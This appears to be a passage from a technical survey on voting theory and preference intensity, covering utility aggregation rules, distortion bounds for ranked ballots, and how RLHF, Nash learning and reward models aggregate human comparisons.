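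People may also not know how strong their own preferences are. In *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, Carroll (2018) shows that asking people only to rank the options can be justified if they have this kind of uncertainty and the method is strictly required to be robust to it. He notes that without that requirement, asking about strength may help with incentives even when the organiser's goal depends only on rankings. Surveys can test how consistently people answer questions about strength.

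### Adding, multiplying or protecting the worst off

A rule can use intensity without adding it up. Moore and colleagues compare the sum with the Nash product, which multiplies utilities, and with the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off group does best, which they associate with the philosopher John Rawls. For groups of equal size, the three rules can pick three different policies:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
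|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | **144** | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

The sum also requires every group to use the same unit. If Group 3's utilities were all multiplied by ten, the sums would become 30, 44 and 48, and the third policy would win. The products would all grow tenfold, so the second policy would stay ahead. The product therefore doesn't require comparing units between people, but it does need a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every number in the original table changes the products to 4,400, 3,744 and 2,744, which puts the first policy ahead, but leaves the order of the sums unchanged. In bargaining theory, where the product comes from, zero is what each side gets if there is no agreement, but a public consultation has no obvious equivalent.

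Multiplying utilities gives odd results when each voter's worst option is set to 0. In the running example, some voters value R at 0 and others value F at 0, so both products are 0, and W wins even if it is worth only 0.01 to everyone. Any single voter can veto an option by valuing it at 0. Moore and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only utilities of 1 or more. If we add 1 to every utility in the running example, W beats R when it is worth more than about 0.46, compared with 0.55 under the sum. The product then favors compromises slightly more than the sum does, but W still beats R when it is worth 0.9 and loses to R when it is worth 0.3.

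Anyone who combines utilities by multiplying them must give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose two people face a choice between a certain (4, 4) and a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Both prefer the toss, which gives each an average utility of 5. If the group multiplies utilities after the toss, the toss is worth 9 whichever way it lands and the certain option is worth 16, so the group rejects what both people want. If the group multiplies average utilities instead, the toss is worth 25 and the group agrees with both people. But valuing the toss at 25 when both of its outcomes are worth 9 violates expected utility theory.

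### How people decide for others

Moore and colleagues tested which rule fits ordinary people's judgements. They asked US adults on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equal groups. The proposals shortened waits or journeys, lengthened lives or cut the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, one proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The sum of the savings favours the first proposal, by 203 to 153, and their product favours the second, by 132,651 to 10,201.

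Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which area represented the sum, a chart in which volume represented the product, or both charts. There were 102 participants in each condition. In the main set of scenarios where the rules disagreed, they answered as follows:

| Charts | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
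| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |

The product did best with the area chart, even though that chart should have helped the sum. The product also beat the worst-off rule and a version of the sum with an inequality penalty of any size.

These results are weaker evidence against adding utilities than they seem. The word "compromise" may itself suggest an even split. When both rules favoured the same option, only 42% of answers given without charts matched it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so many participants probably struggled with the numbers. The numbers were also in dollars, days and years, not utilities. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so someone who thinks the first $50 saved matters more than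 the next $50 could choose the option with the highest product while still adding utilities.

The choice between the two rules may also rarely matter. When Moore and colleagues applied both to existing datasets, the rules gave different results in 89 of 12,600 cases from Moral Machines, a study of dilemmas for self-driving cars, and in 1,521 of 98,694 from Value Kaleidoscope, a project on values in everyday dilemmas. The second rate is about 1.5%, though the paper gives it as 15%. The researchers call these rates ballpark figures.

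In January 2021, Ambuehl and Bernheim had 405 Swiss students act as planners, choosing how to assign tasks to groups of five online workers. The planners saw only how each worker ranked the assignments. They did not know what the assignments were, so they could not impose their own tastes. They made decisions for 17 sets of rankings over three options, and one planner in four was matched with a real group.

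In one set of rankings, which was close to a smaller version of the running example, three workers ranked the options CBA and two ranked them ABC. The compromise, B, was nobody's favourite, but 61% of planners chose it, while 38% chose the majority's favourite, C. When the split was four to one, 29% still chose the compromise. Over all 17 decisions, 62.5% of planners best fitted a positional rule that gives the middle rank more than half a point. Fewer than 5% best fitted pairwise majority rule, or 10.6% when the researchers counted every way of extending it to cases with no Condorcet winner.

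The planners also seemed to infer strength of preference from the rankings. In one case, three workers preferred B to A and two preferred A to B, but one worker ranked B last, below a third option C, and nobody ranked A last. In this case, 63% of planners chose A. When C was unavailable but still appeared in the rankings, 57% chose A, and when the researchers removed C from the rankings too, fewer than 1% did. The workers' preferences between A and B were the same each time, so most planners seemed to treat C's position as a hint about how bad B was for one worker.

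Many planners seem to care about sparing people their last choice for its own sake, not only about intensity of preference. Planners also estimated the lowest pay that workers would accept for their first, second and third choices of task. Those who thought the middle task was nearly as good as the best tended to give middle ranks more points, but the link was weak. In a second series of decisions, about donations to political parties, planners mostly used similar rules, even though their estimates of intensity there were unrelated to their estimates for the tasks.

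In follow-up samples of 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who allocated donations to charity, only 8.0% and 5.8% consistently chose the Condorcet winner in two problems designed to separate it from the choices of positional rules. Most people in these experiments were therefore not committed to majority rule. When they favor a compromise, they still have to guess how good the middle option is. A score ballot could replace that guess with the voters' own scores, but a public consultation would lack a safeguard that the planners in Zurich had, because the researchers there had designed the workers' questions so that honest rankings were in the workers' interest. In a 2024 revision of the paper, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim warn that rules that are hard to manipulate tend to produce outcomes that people find unappealing.

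## How much welfare is lost when ballots record only order?

In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, a measure of how much welfare can be lost by guessing people's utilities from their rankings. It assumes voters are honest, so it includes welfare lost because of missing information but not because of misreporting.

### Distortion in the running example

If we know everyone's utilities, the distortion of electing an option is

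(highest welfare of any option) / (welfare of the elected option)

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) defines the distortion for a given set of rankings as the largest ratio of the best possible welfare to the winner's welfare, over all utilities that fit those rankings. The distortion of a rule is the largest value over all possible sets of rankings. If the rule picks the winner by lottery, the ratio uses expected welfare in place of the winner's welfare. A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is ever lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the winner may deliver only half of what was possible.

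In the running example, 55 people rank the options RWF and 45 rank them FWR. On the 0-to-1 scale, the total welfare is 55 for R and 45 for F, but it could be anything from 0 to 100 for W. Electing R or F loses the most welfare if everyone finds W almost perfect. W's welfare would then be close to 1.82 times R's (100/55) and 2.22 times F's (100/45). If W is elected, the ratio has no upper limit because W might be worth nothing to anyone, so R is the safest single choice.

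A lottery can reduce the worst-case loss further, though it is never as good as knowing what W is worth. Suppose R wins with probability 20/29, about 69%, and W wins otherwise. If W is worthless, expected welfare is 37.9 when 55 was possible. If W is perfect, expected welfare is 69 when 100 was possible. In both cases the best possible welfare is 1.45 times the expected welfare, and the ratio is lower for any value of W in between.

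Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (2018) that honest score ballots on this scale have a distortion of 1, meaning they lose no welfare. A majority vote between two options also has a distortion of 1, so ranked ballots can lose welfare only with three or more options.

### Longer lists of options

Most research on distortion instead scales each voter's utilities to add up to 1. A voter who is indifferent among three options gives each of them ⅓, and a voter who cares about only one gives it 1 and the others 0. Unlike the 0-to-1 scale, this lets some voters have much more at stake than others. In the running example, the change of scale raises the distortion of R from 1.82 to 3.45. In the worst case, the 55 now barely care which option wins and the 45 care only about F, so F has a welfare of 63.3 and R has 18.3.

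The losses can grow quickly with the number of options, *m*. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Caragiannis and Procaccia showed that the distortion of plurality grows no faster than *m*². With *n* voters, at least *n*/*m* rank the plurality winner first, and each of them values it at 1/*m* or more. Its welfare is therefore at least *n*/*m*², while no option's welfare can exceed *n*. Caragiannis and colleagues later proved that no rule without a lottery has distortion that grows more slowly than this.

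Suppose 90 people rank ten options. Nine of the options get ten first places each, and everyone ranks the tenth option second. If the rule elects the tenth option, everyone may have cared only about their favourite, which gives the winner a welfare of 0. If the rule elects one of the nine favourites, its ten supporters may value all ten options equally, at 0.1 each, while the other 80 people split their utility equally between their own favourite and the tenth option, at 0.5 each. The winner then has a welfare of 1, and the tenth option has 41.

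Borda elects the tenth option here, and so does pairwise majority, because the tenth option beats each of the others by 80 to 10. Both rules therefore have unlimited distortion, while plurality, which ignores everything below first place, has the best guarantee available. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, regard this as a long-standing tension in the theory, because Borda and pairwise rules are better in most other respects. They resolve it by assuming that rankings are noisy, so a voter is more likely, but not certain, to put an option higher if she values it more. On that assumption, 90 people would be very unlikely to all rank a worthless option second. This noise also gives pairwise training data some information about strength of preference, which matters for RLHF.

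On the 0-to-1 scale, the losses grow more slowly. The plurality winner's supporters all value it at 1, so its welfare is at least *n*/*m* and its distortion is at most *m*. In the ten-option example, a favourite has welfare of at least 10 and the tenth option has at most 90, so the ratio is at most 9 instead of 41.

Choosing by lottery reduces the worst-case loss to a factor on the order of √*m* for *m* options. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that no lottery based on rankings can improve on that order when each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose 1,000 people rank 100 options, and ten of the options get 100 first places each. Any lottery gives at least one of those ten a chance of 10% or less. If that option's supporters care about nothing else and the other 900 people are indifferent among all the options, its welfare is 109 and every other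 option's is 9. The lottery then yields at most 19 on average, so the best option's welfare is at least 5.7 times as high.

In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) found a lottery that achieves the √*m* rate on both scales. It draws on methods for choosing representative committees, which aim to give as many voters as possible a member they rank highly. This helps because the greatest danger is neglecting a group that feels strongly when everyone else is indifferent.

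### Marking the large gaps

In *Voting with Preference Intensities*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023) study a ranked ballot that also records a little information about strength. Voters can mark a large gap between neighbouring options by writing R ≫ W instead of R > W. A mark means the lower option is worth at most α times as much as the higher one, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With α = ½, a voter in the larger group of the running example writes R > W ≫ F if W is worth 0.9 to her, and R ≫ W ≫ F if W is worth 0.3. Her choice of > or ≫ after R gives the same information as the choice between A and B on an (A,B)-ballot with a cut-off of ½.

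If marking is optional, the general guarantees don't improve, because in the worst case nobody marks anything. They improve if every voter has a large gap after her favourite, in which case the best deterministic guarantee grows as α²*m*² + 1 instead of *m*². By the formula in the proof, plurality's guarantee for ten options is 55 with no such gap, and 22 when α = ½. But plurality doesn't use the marks, so this improvement comes from voters having clear favourites, not from the ballot.

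If marking is compulsory, the organiser can also infer from a missing mark that the gap is small. Kahng and colleagues prove that the distortion of a deterministic rule must still grow at least as fast as *m*^(5/4). It is not known whether any such rule has distortion that grows more slowly than *m*². For lotteries, distortion still grows as √*m* when marks are compulsory, whatever the value of α.

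Asking voters for a few utilities as well as a ranking can reduce distortion more. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results by Amanatidis and colleagues on this approach. Asking each voter for the utility of one option reduces the growth of distortion under deterministic rules from *m*² to *m*. If the number of questions grows as (log *m*)², distortion stays constant however many options there are.

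| Ballot, with utilities that add up to 1 | Best deterministic rule | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | *m*² | √*m* |
| Ranking with optional marks | *m*² | √*m* |
| Ranking with compulsory marks | Between *m*^(5/4) and *m*² | √*m* |
| Ranking plus about (log *m*)² numerical questions per voter | Constant | Constant |

These rates cover every possible set of ballots, including those on which the marks don't help. Kahng and colleagues therefore also calculate the "price of ignorance", which is the distortion of a result chosen from the rankings alone divided by the distortion of the best result that could be chosen with the marks. In the worst case, this ratio is of order √*m* for lotteries, for any fixed α below 1. For deterministic rules, it is at least of order *m* when marks are optional, and can be higher when they are compulsory, approaching *m*² as α nears 1.

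The proof for lotteries resembles the example with 100 options. The supporters of the neglected option mark every gap, and nobody else marks any. With α = ½, each supporter must then value her favourite at no less than half of her total utility, so electing it is fairly safe. A lottery that ignores the marks gives it only a 10% chance. However, with 100 options, the formula in the proof guarantees only that the price is at least 1.25, and it takes 10,000 options to raise that bound to 12.5. The result shows how losses grow on very long lists, but it is of little use for judging a vote on three or four policies.

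Abbaszadeh and colleagues study the same ballot under the assumption that voters and options have positions in a space, and that voters are less satisfied with options further from them. This rules out many of the extreme cases, and the best deterministic rule for ordinary rankings has a distortion of 3 however many options there are. Compulsory marks can reduce the distortion to well below 3 if voters have their first large gap near the top of their rankings. Ignoring optional marks can make the guarantee about 2.8 times worse with ten options and α = ½. It is unclear whether opinions about AI behaviour have this spatial structure, and in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) think the assumption is hard to justify in most settings.

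### The best scores on average

Gonczarowski and colleagues also consider worst-case distortion "arguably too conservative". The alternative is to assume a probability distribution for voters' utilities and find the rule that does best on average. Boutilier and colleagues did this for the case where each voter's utilities are drawn, independently of other voters' utilities, from the same distribution, which favours no option in advance. The best rule is then a positional scoring rule that gives each rank points equal to the expected utility of the option in that rank.

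If a voter ranks an option second, our best estimate of its utility to her is the average utility of second-ranked options. The rule uses these averages as scores, so an option's total score across voters equals its expected welfare, and the option with the highest score has the highest expected welfare. This assumes that voters rank honestly. The same scores may not be best when people vote strategically.

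Borda is optimal when utilities are uniformly distributed, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Three independent draws, sorted from highest to lowest, average ¾, ½ and ¼, and Borda is optimal whenever these averages are equally spaced. It is also optimal if the best and worst options are fixed at 1 and 0 and only the middle value is uniform, since its average is ½. Other distributions have different optimal scores. If utilities follow an exponential distribution, in which high values are rare, the best scores for three options are (1, ⅓, 0).

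*On the Justice of Voting Systems* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2006) calculates how often each rule picks the option with the highest welfare when two honest voters with uniform utilities choose among three options. Borda does so 73.9% of the time, negative voting 65% and plurality 64.2%. Rules that give the middle rank between zero and half a point do slightly better than Borda, at 74.3%. This is consistent with Borda's optimality, because the measure ignores how much welfare is lost when a rule misses the best option.

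An organiser rarely knows the distribution of utilities in advance, and Gonczarowski and colleagues designed binomial voting for that case. With three options its scores are (7, 4, 1), evenly spaced like Borda's. With four they are (15, 11, 5, 1), and the largest drop is between second and third place. For any distribution between 0 and 1, the rule's expected welfare is at least m/2 times the highest that rankings allow, where m is the median utility. If the median is ½, that guarantees only a quarter of the highest.

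### Other measures of welfare

Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, extend the formula to a family of welfare measures called power means:

(average of *u*^*p* across voters)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* = 1 gives average utility. As *p* approaches 0, the measure ranks options the same way as the Nash product. Very negative values of *p* give almost all the weight to the worst-off voter, and very large positive values give it to the best-off.

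For any finite *p*, the best positional rule again uses expected values, but it transforms utilities before averaging them. For the Nash product, the transformation is the logarithm, which gives scores of (1, ⅔, 0) with three options and uniform utilities, compared with Borda's (1, ½, 0). As the weight on the worst-off voter increases, the best scores approach negative voting, provided that utilities stay above some positive minimum, and as the weight on the best-off voter increases, they approach plurality. A planner who dislikes inequality therefore has a reason to give the middle rank more than half a point, as most of Ambuehl and Bernheim's planners did.

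These results hold only in the limit of many voters, except in special cases such as average utility. In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, the optimal scores usually produced much more welfare than the standard rules, and no standard rule was close to optimal in every setting. Armstrong and Mattei also examined rules that elect each option with a probability proportional to its points. If voters' utilities are independent, the best of these rules picks a voter at random and elects her favourite, whichever measure of welfare is used. But these lotteries did much worse in the simulations than electing the option with the most points, although lotteries have better worst-case guarantees.

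### Why the two approaches disagree

In the ten-option example, the tenth option is the only one to avoid under the worst-case analysis, because it might be worth nothing to all 90 people. If utilities are independent and uniform, a second-ranked option out of ten is worth 0.82 on average. The tenth option, which everyone ranks second, then has an expected welfare of about 74, while the nine favourites average about 42. Borda chooses the tenth option, so its choice from the same ballots is unacceptable under the worst-case analysis but very good under this one.

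Worst-case analysis allows all the voters' utilities to be unfavourable at once. Independence makes this very unlikely, because voters who like an option less than expected offset those who like it more. The running example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a Borda count elects R, whose welfare is 55:

| Utility of W | Expected welfare of the best option | Expected loss from electing R |
|---|---|---|
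| 1 for everyone (the worst case) | 100 | 45 |
| The same for everyone, with any value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 65.1 | 10.1 |
| Different for each voter, independent and uniform | 55.05 | 0.05 |

In the last two rows, no rule based on rankings alone can do better on average, because the expected welfare of W is only 50. The voters' middle utilities have the same distribution in both rows, but the loss is about 200 times larger in the second because everyone's utility for W rises and falls together, so the errors don't cancel.

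Armstrong and Mattei themselves call independence between voters "quite misaligned with reality". When they simulated voters and options with positions in a space, the best scores often differed from those their formula gives. Voters' views on AI behaviour are also likely to be related. For example, if the warnings in W are badly written, they will annoy both people who wanted a refusal and people who wanted a full answer. A public consultation would therefore probably lose more welfare than the theory's small average losses suggest, but less than its worst case. An organiser who can get honest answers could narrow this range by asking a random sample of voters to score the options and checking how far the average score for W is from ½.

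## Do pairwise comparisons reveal strength when a model is trained on them?

Most RLHF data consists of pairwise choices, and a single choice records only which response a person preferred. But people aren't perfectly consistent. Someone who finds two responses almost equally good will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, but she will reject a response she hates almost every time. How often she picks one response over another is therefore a clue to how strongly she prefers it.

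### From utility gaps to choice frequencies

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the probability that a person picks x over y is a logistic function of the gap between their utilities:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The positive number β sets how closely choices follow utility. If two options have equal utility, the probability of choosing either one is 50%. As the gap in utility widens, the probability of choosing the higher-utility option rises towards 100%, quickly at first and then more slowly.

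In the running example, a voter in the larger group values R at 1, so the gap between R and W is 0.1 if W is worth 0.9 to her and 0.7 if it is worth 0.3. Her choices would then look like this:

| β | Picks R over W if W is worth 0.9 | Picks R over W if W is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 66.8% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 100% |

The calculation also works backwards. If she picks R with probability *p*, the gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/β, so 62.2% with β = 5 gives a gap of 0.1. If β is unknown, we can work it out from her choices between R and F, whose gap is 1 by definition on the 0-to-1 scale. Comparing her with someone else still requires an assumption, because a person who cares twice as much and a person who chooses twice as consistently produce the same data.

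The fewer errors a person makes, the less their choices reveal about the strength of their preferences. With β = 50, telling a gap of 0.1 from a gap of 0.7 would take hundreds of repeated choices. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that comparisons reveal nothing about strength when choices are free of error.

### Pooling different people's choices

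A developer rarely has many repeated choices by the same person. RLHF instead pools everyone's choices and fits one reward to each response, as if one person had made all the choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user".

The fitted rewards put the responses in the same order as Borda, which ranks them by average win rate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If a response wins more often than its reward predicts, raising the reward improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the reward does. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate therefore equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so responses with higher average win rates get higher rewards.

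The identity behind this proof goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Because the choices are noisy, though, this Borda count differs from one based on rankings. If all 100 people in the running example follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average win rates are as follows:

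| Option | β = 5, W worth 0.9 | β = 5, W worth 0.3 | β = 50, W worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 45% | **58%** | **55%** |
| W | **68%** | 42% | 50% |
| F | 37% | 49% | 45% |

With β = 5, the option with the highest welfare wins in both cases, which no rule based on rankings alone can achieve. When W is worth 0.9, the 55 people who prefer R to W pick R only 62% of the time, while the other 45 pick W almost every time, so W wins 65% of its contests with R. With β = 50, the 55 hardly ever pick W over R, so R wins even though W has the higher welfare.

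Halpern, Micha and colleagues report that many well-known projects take a majority vote among the annotators on each pair and record only the winner before training, so a 51% win counts the same as a 99% win. Fitting rewards to these labels ranks responses by how many majority votes they win, which is known as Copeland's rule.

We can't always identify the best option from pooled choices, even with all the frequencies intact. Suppose β = 5, 20 people value X at 1 and Y at 0, and 80 people value X at 0 and Y at 0.1. Total welfare is 20 for X and 8 for Y. But the first group picks X 99.3% of the time and the second picks it 37.8% of the time, so X wins about half of all comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. If the values of X and Y were swapped, the data would look the same, but Y would be the better option.

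The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it moves the choice frequency only four times as far from 50% (49 percentage points instead of 12). Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should. If the choice probability rose in a straight line with the gap, the errors would cancel and we could calculate the average gap from the average win rate.

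### When Borda overrules a majority

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection to RLHF, that it can go against the majority. In its example, five people choose a favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. The Borda counts are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red wins although three of the five people prefer blue.

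The test used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and 2,048 synthetic comparisons that matched these rankings. After RLHF, the model answered "red" with a probability close to 1. When green was removed from the options, RLHF produced "blue", although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed.

The rankings don't contain enough information to determine whether red is the wrong answer. On the 0-to-1 scale, blue has a total welfare of 3. Red has a total of 2 plus its value to the three people who rank it second, so red is the better choice if they value it at more than ⅓ on average. The example shows that RLHF can violate majority rule, but not that it reduces welfare.

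Borda's sensitivity to the list of options is harder to defend, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose we add a slightly reworded copy of F to the running example, and everyone ranks the copy just below the original. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place, F gets 190 points, R gets 165, W gets 155 and the copy gets 90. F now wins, although it came last without the copy.

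Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe Procaccia and co-authors' remedy, which gives less weight to comparisons involving responses with many close neighbours. Someone still has to define how similar two responses must be to count as neighbours. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) instead assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. The resulting limits on lost welfare depend on the number of features, not the number of responses, so duplicates don't weaken them.

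### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model as a player in a game against a rival model, instead of training it to maximize a single reward. Both models respond to the same prompt, and the trained model's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response to the rival's. The goal is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without limits on how far training may change the model, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery would beat it on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. Blue is the Condorcet winner in the colour example, and the Gemma model trained this way answered "blue" almost every time, whether or not green was an option.

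If the majorities form a cycle, the rule chooses among the options at random, with weighted probabilities. In the cycle of 23 voters from Conitzer and colleagues, X beats Y by one vote, Y beats Z by three and Z beats X by seven. The maximal lottery picks X with probability 3/11, Y with 7/11 and Z with 1/11. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so every option has an expected margin of zero against the lottery. Z, the Borda winner, is the least likely choice. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on a symmetrical cycle of three colours, Nash learning produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

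Adding exact duplicates of an answer can't change its total probability under this rule, though adding near-duplicates can. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof that it is the only rule of its kind to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions for lotteries.

None of these guarantees concerns the strength of preferences. If people choose without error in the running example, Nash learning gives R a probability of 1 whether W is worth 0.9 or 0.3. If they choose noisily, with β = 5, it selects W when W is worth 0.9 and R when W is worth 0.3, as RLHF does. In both methods, any information about strength comes from the noise in people's choices.

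### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues calculate each method's distortion, or worst-case loss of welfare. They assume that everyone has the same β and chooses honestly, and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. They don't fix each person's best and worst options at 1 and 0, so some people may have little at stake.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

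(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. The proof extends the example of the 20 and the 80 to a long list of options. The 20 value one special option at 1 and the rest at 0, while the 80 value the special option at 0 and all the others slightly. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50–50, so nothing in the data points to the special option and any method will probably miss it.

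Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. Its policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the highest-welfare policy. Gölz and colleagues convert this win rate into a bound on welfare by replacing the logistic curve with straight lines that bound it. The policy's welfare falls short of the highest by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the curve's steepest slope, at a gap of 0, to its average slope between 0 and 1. For Borda, the same argument takes two steps, so the proven limit is the square of that ratio.

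| β | Nash learning, and the best any method can guarantee | Proven limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. Neither figure grows with the number of options, but Borda's distortion is unlimited when people rank without error. The guarantees get worse as β rises because people's choices become more consistent and so carry less information about strength. When β is low, however, win rates are all close to 50%, so measuring them takes more comparisons.

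RLHF can do far worse when the developer limits how much training can change the model. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, typically the model before RLHF. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c, in which almost all comparisons involve c but the reference model hardly ever produces c. Under the limit, training can only shift probability between a and b.

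Suppose β = 10 and a population of 10,000 compares responses a, b and c. All but three people value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The other three value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Against c, b wins about 3.5 times in 10,000 and a about 2.7 times. Since c dominates the data, b gets a higher reward than a, and RLHF moves towards b even though a has more than 300 times the welfare of b. In cases like this, the welfare loss grows exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps the guarantee in the table because it compares the trained model only with alternatives under the same limit.

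*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference model produces. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both the reply and the paper it answers. The reply studies RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning the learned scores are kept within limits. In a representative case, distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the reference model. If no response is more than ten times as common in one as in the other, B is about 2.3. If the two distributions match, distortion is of order β, the same as for Nash learning apart from a constant factor.

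The two papers are consistent. Gölz and colleagues left the matched case open, and their example has an extreme mismatch. The reply's title describes RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner", but with distortion of order β, it can still lose more than half of the possible welfare when β is 5. The practical disagreement is over how far real comparison data differ from what models produce, and neither result measures that. A developer can reduce the difference by collecting comparisons between responses sampled from the model it is about to train.

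Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee for Nash learning to groups of users. Their method trains one model that may answer members of different groups differently, and the distortion limit holds within every group at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both losses are small by the standards of the worst-case theory. Serving people differently also avoids some conflicts. In the running example, giving everyone their favourite option would produce a welfare of 100, more than any single policy, but a developer may not be willing to let users choose their own rules for lockpicking.

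### Reward models that generalise

The match between RLHF and Borda assumes that every response can have any reward. Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate rewards from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features. It proves that fitting such rewards to comparisons in the usual way can rank response A below response B even when everyone prefers A. This violates Pareto optimality, which Borda always satisfies.

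Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a model trained on a single voter's comparisons can reverse one of her preferences if its weights have a limited total size. Suppose each response has two features, and the voter's utility is half the first feature plus the second. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1), so she values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05 and prefers c to b. Both comparisons involving a depend mainly on the first feature, and the model reduces its error most by getting them right by a wide margin. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature and ranks c below b.

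Disagreement among several voters limits the weights in much the same way, because training penalizes a large difference in reward when some people choose the other response. If the voter had instead given the scores 0.5, 0 and 0.05, we could have worked out from those scores that the second feature matters twice as much as the first.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree or come from a small neural network with one hidden layer. For rewards that are weighted sums, they restore it by changing the data so that comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses compared are always the same distance apart. Even in this idealised setting, the fitted reward can contradict consistent majorities. Ge and colleagues designed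 a different rule that satisfies both conditions, but it doesn't minimise a loss, as developers do when they train reward models.

Large groups of annotators rarely agree perfectly, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat the principles in constitutional AI as the voters. A violation then means that a response can earn a higher reward than another even though it is less helpful and more toxic. This could matter for public constitutions such as the one Huang and colleagues collected.

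### Collecting more than one choice

Asking each person for a second comparison can reveal information that pooled single choices hide. If half the population strongly prefers X and half strongly prefers Y, X wins half the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if each person compared X and Y twice, those with strong preferences would give the same answer both times, while indifferent people would often switch unless they remembered and repeated their first answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then maximise the sum of utilities, their product or any other measure of welfare.

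Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower limit on distortion still applies to any method that gives little probability to an option that loses every majority contest, however many comparisons each person makes. This includes common methods such as RLHF and Nash learning. To do better, a method must sometimes choose an option that loses every majority contest, because a minority cares about it so much.

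A quick choice may also indicate a strong preference, and developers can record how long people take to answer without asking them extra questions.

The most direct solution is to ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences (2025)* argues that alignment needs this cardinal feedback, and reports that models trained on it earned higher ratings and scored better on preference-based benchmarks than models trained on ordinal feedback. The need is clearest when a change to a model affects many prompts. Suppose a new version raises the utility of nine answers by 0.05 each and lowers the utility of a tenth answer by 0.8. It wins nine comparisons out of ten, but total utility falls by 0.35.

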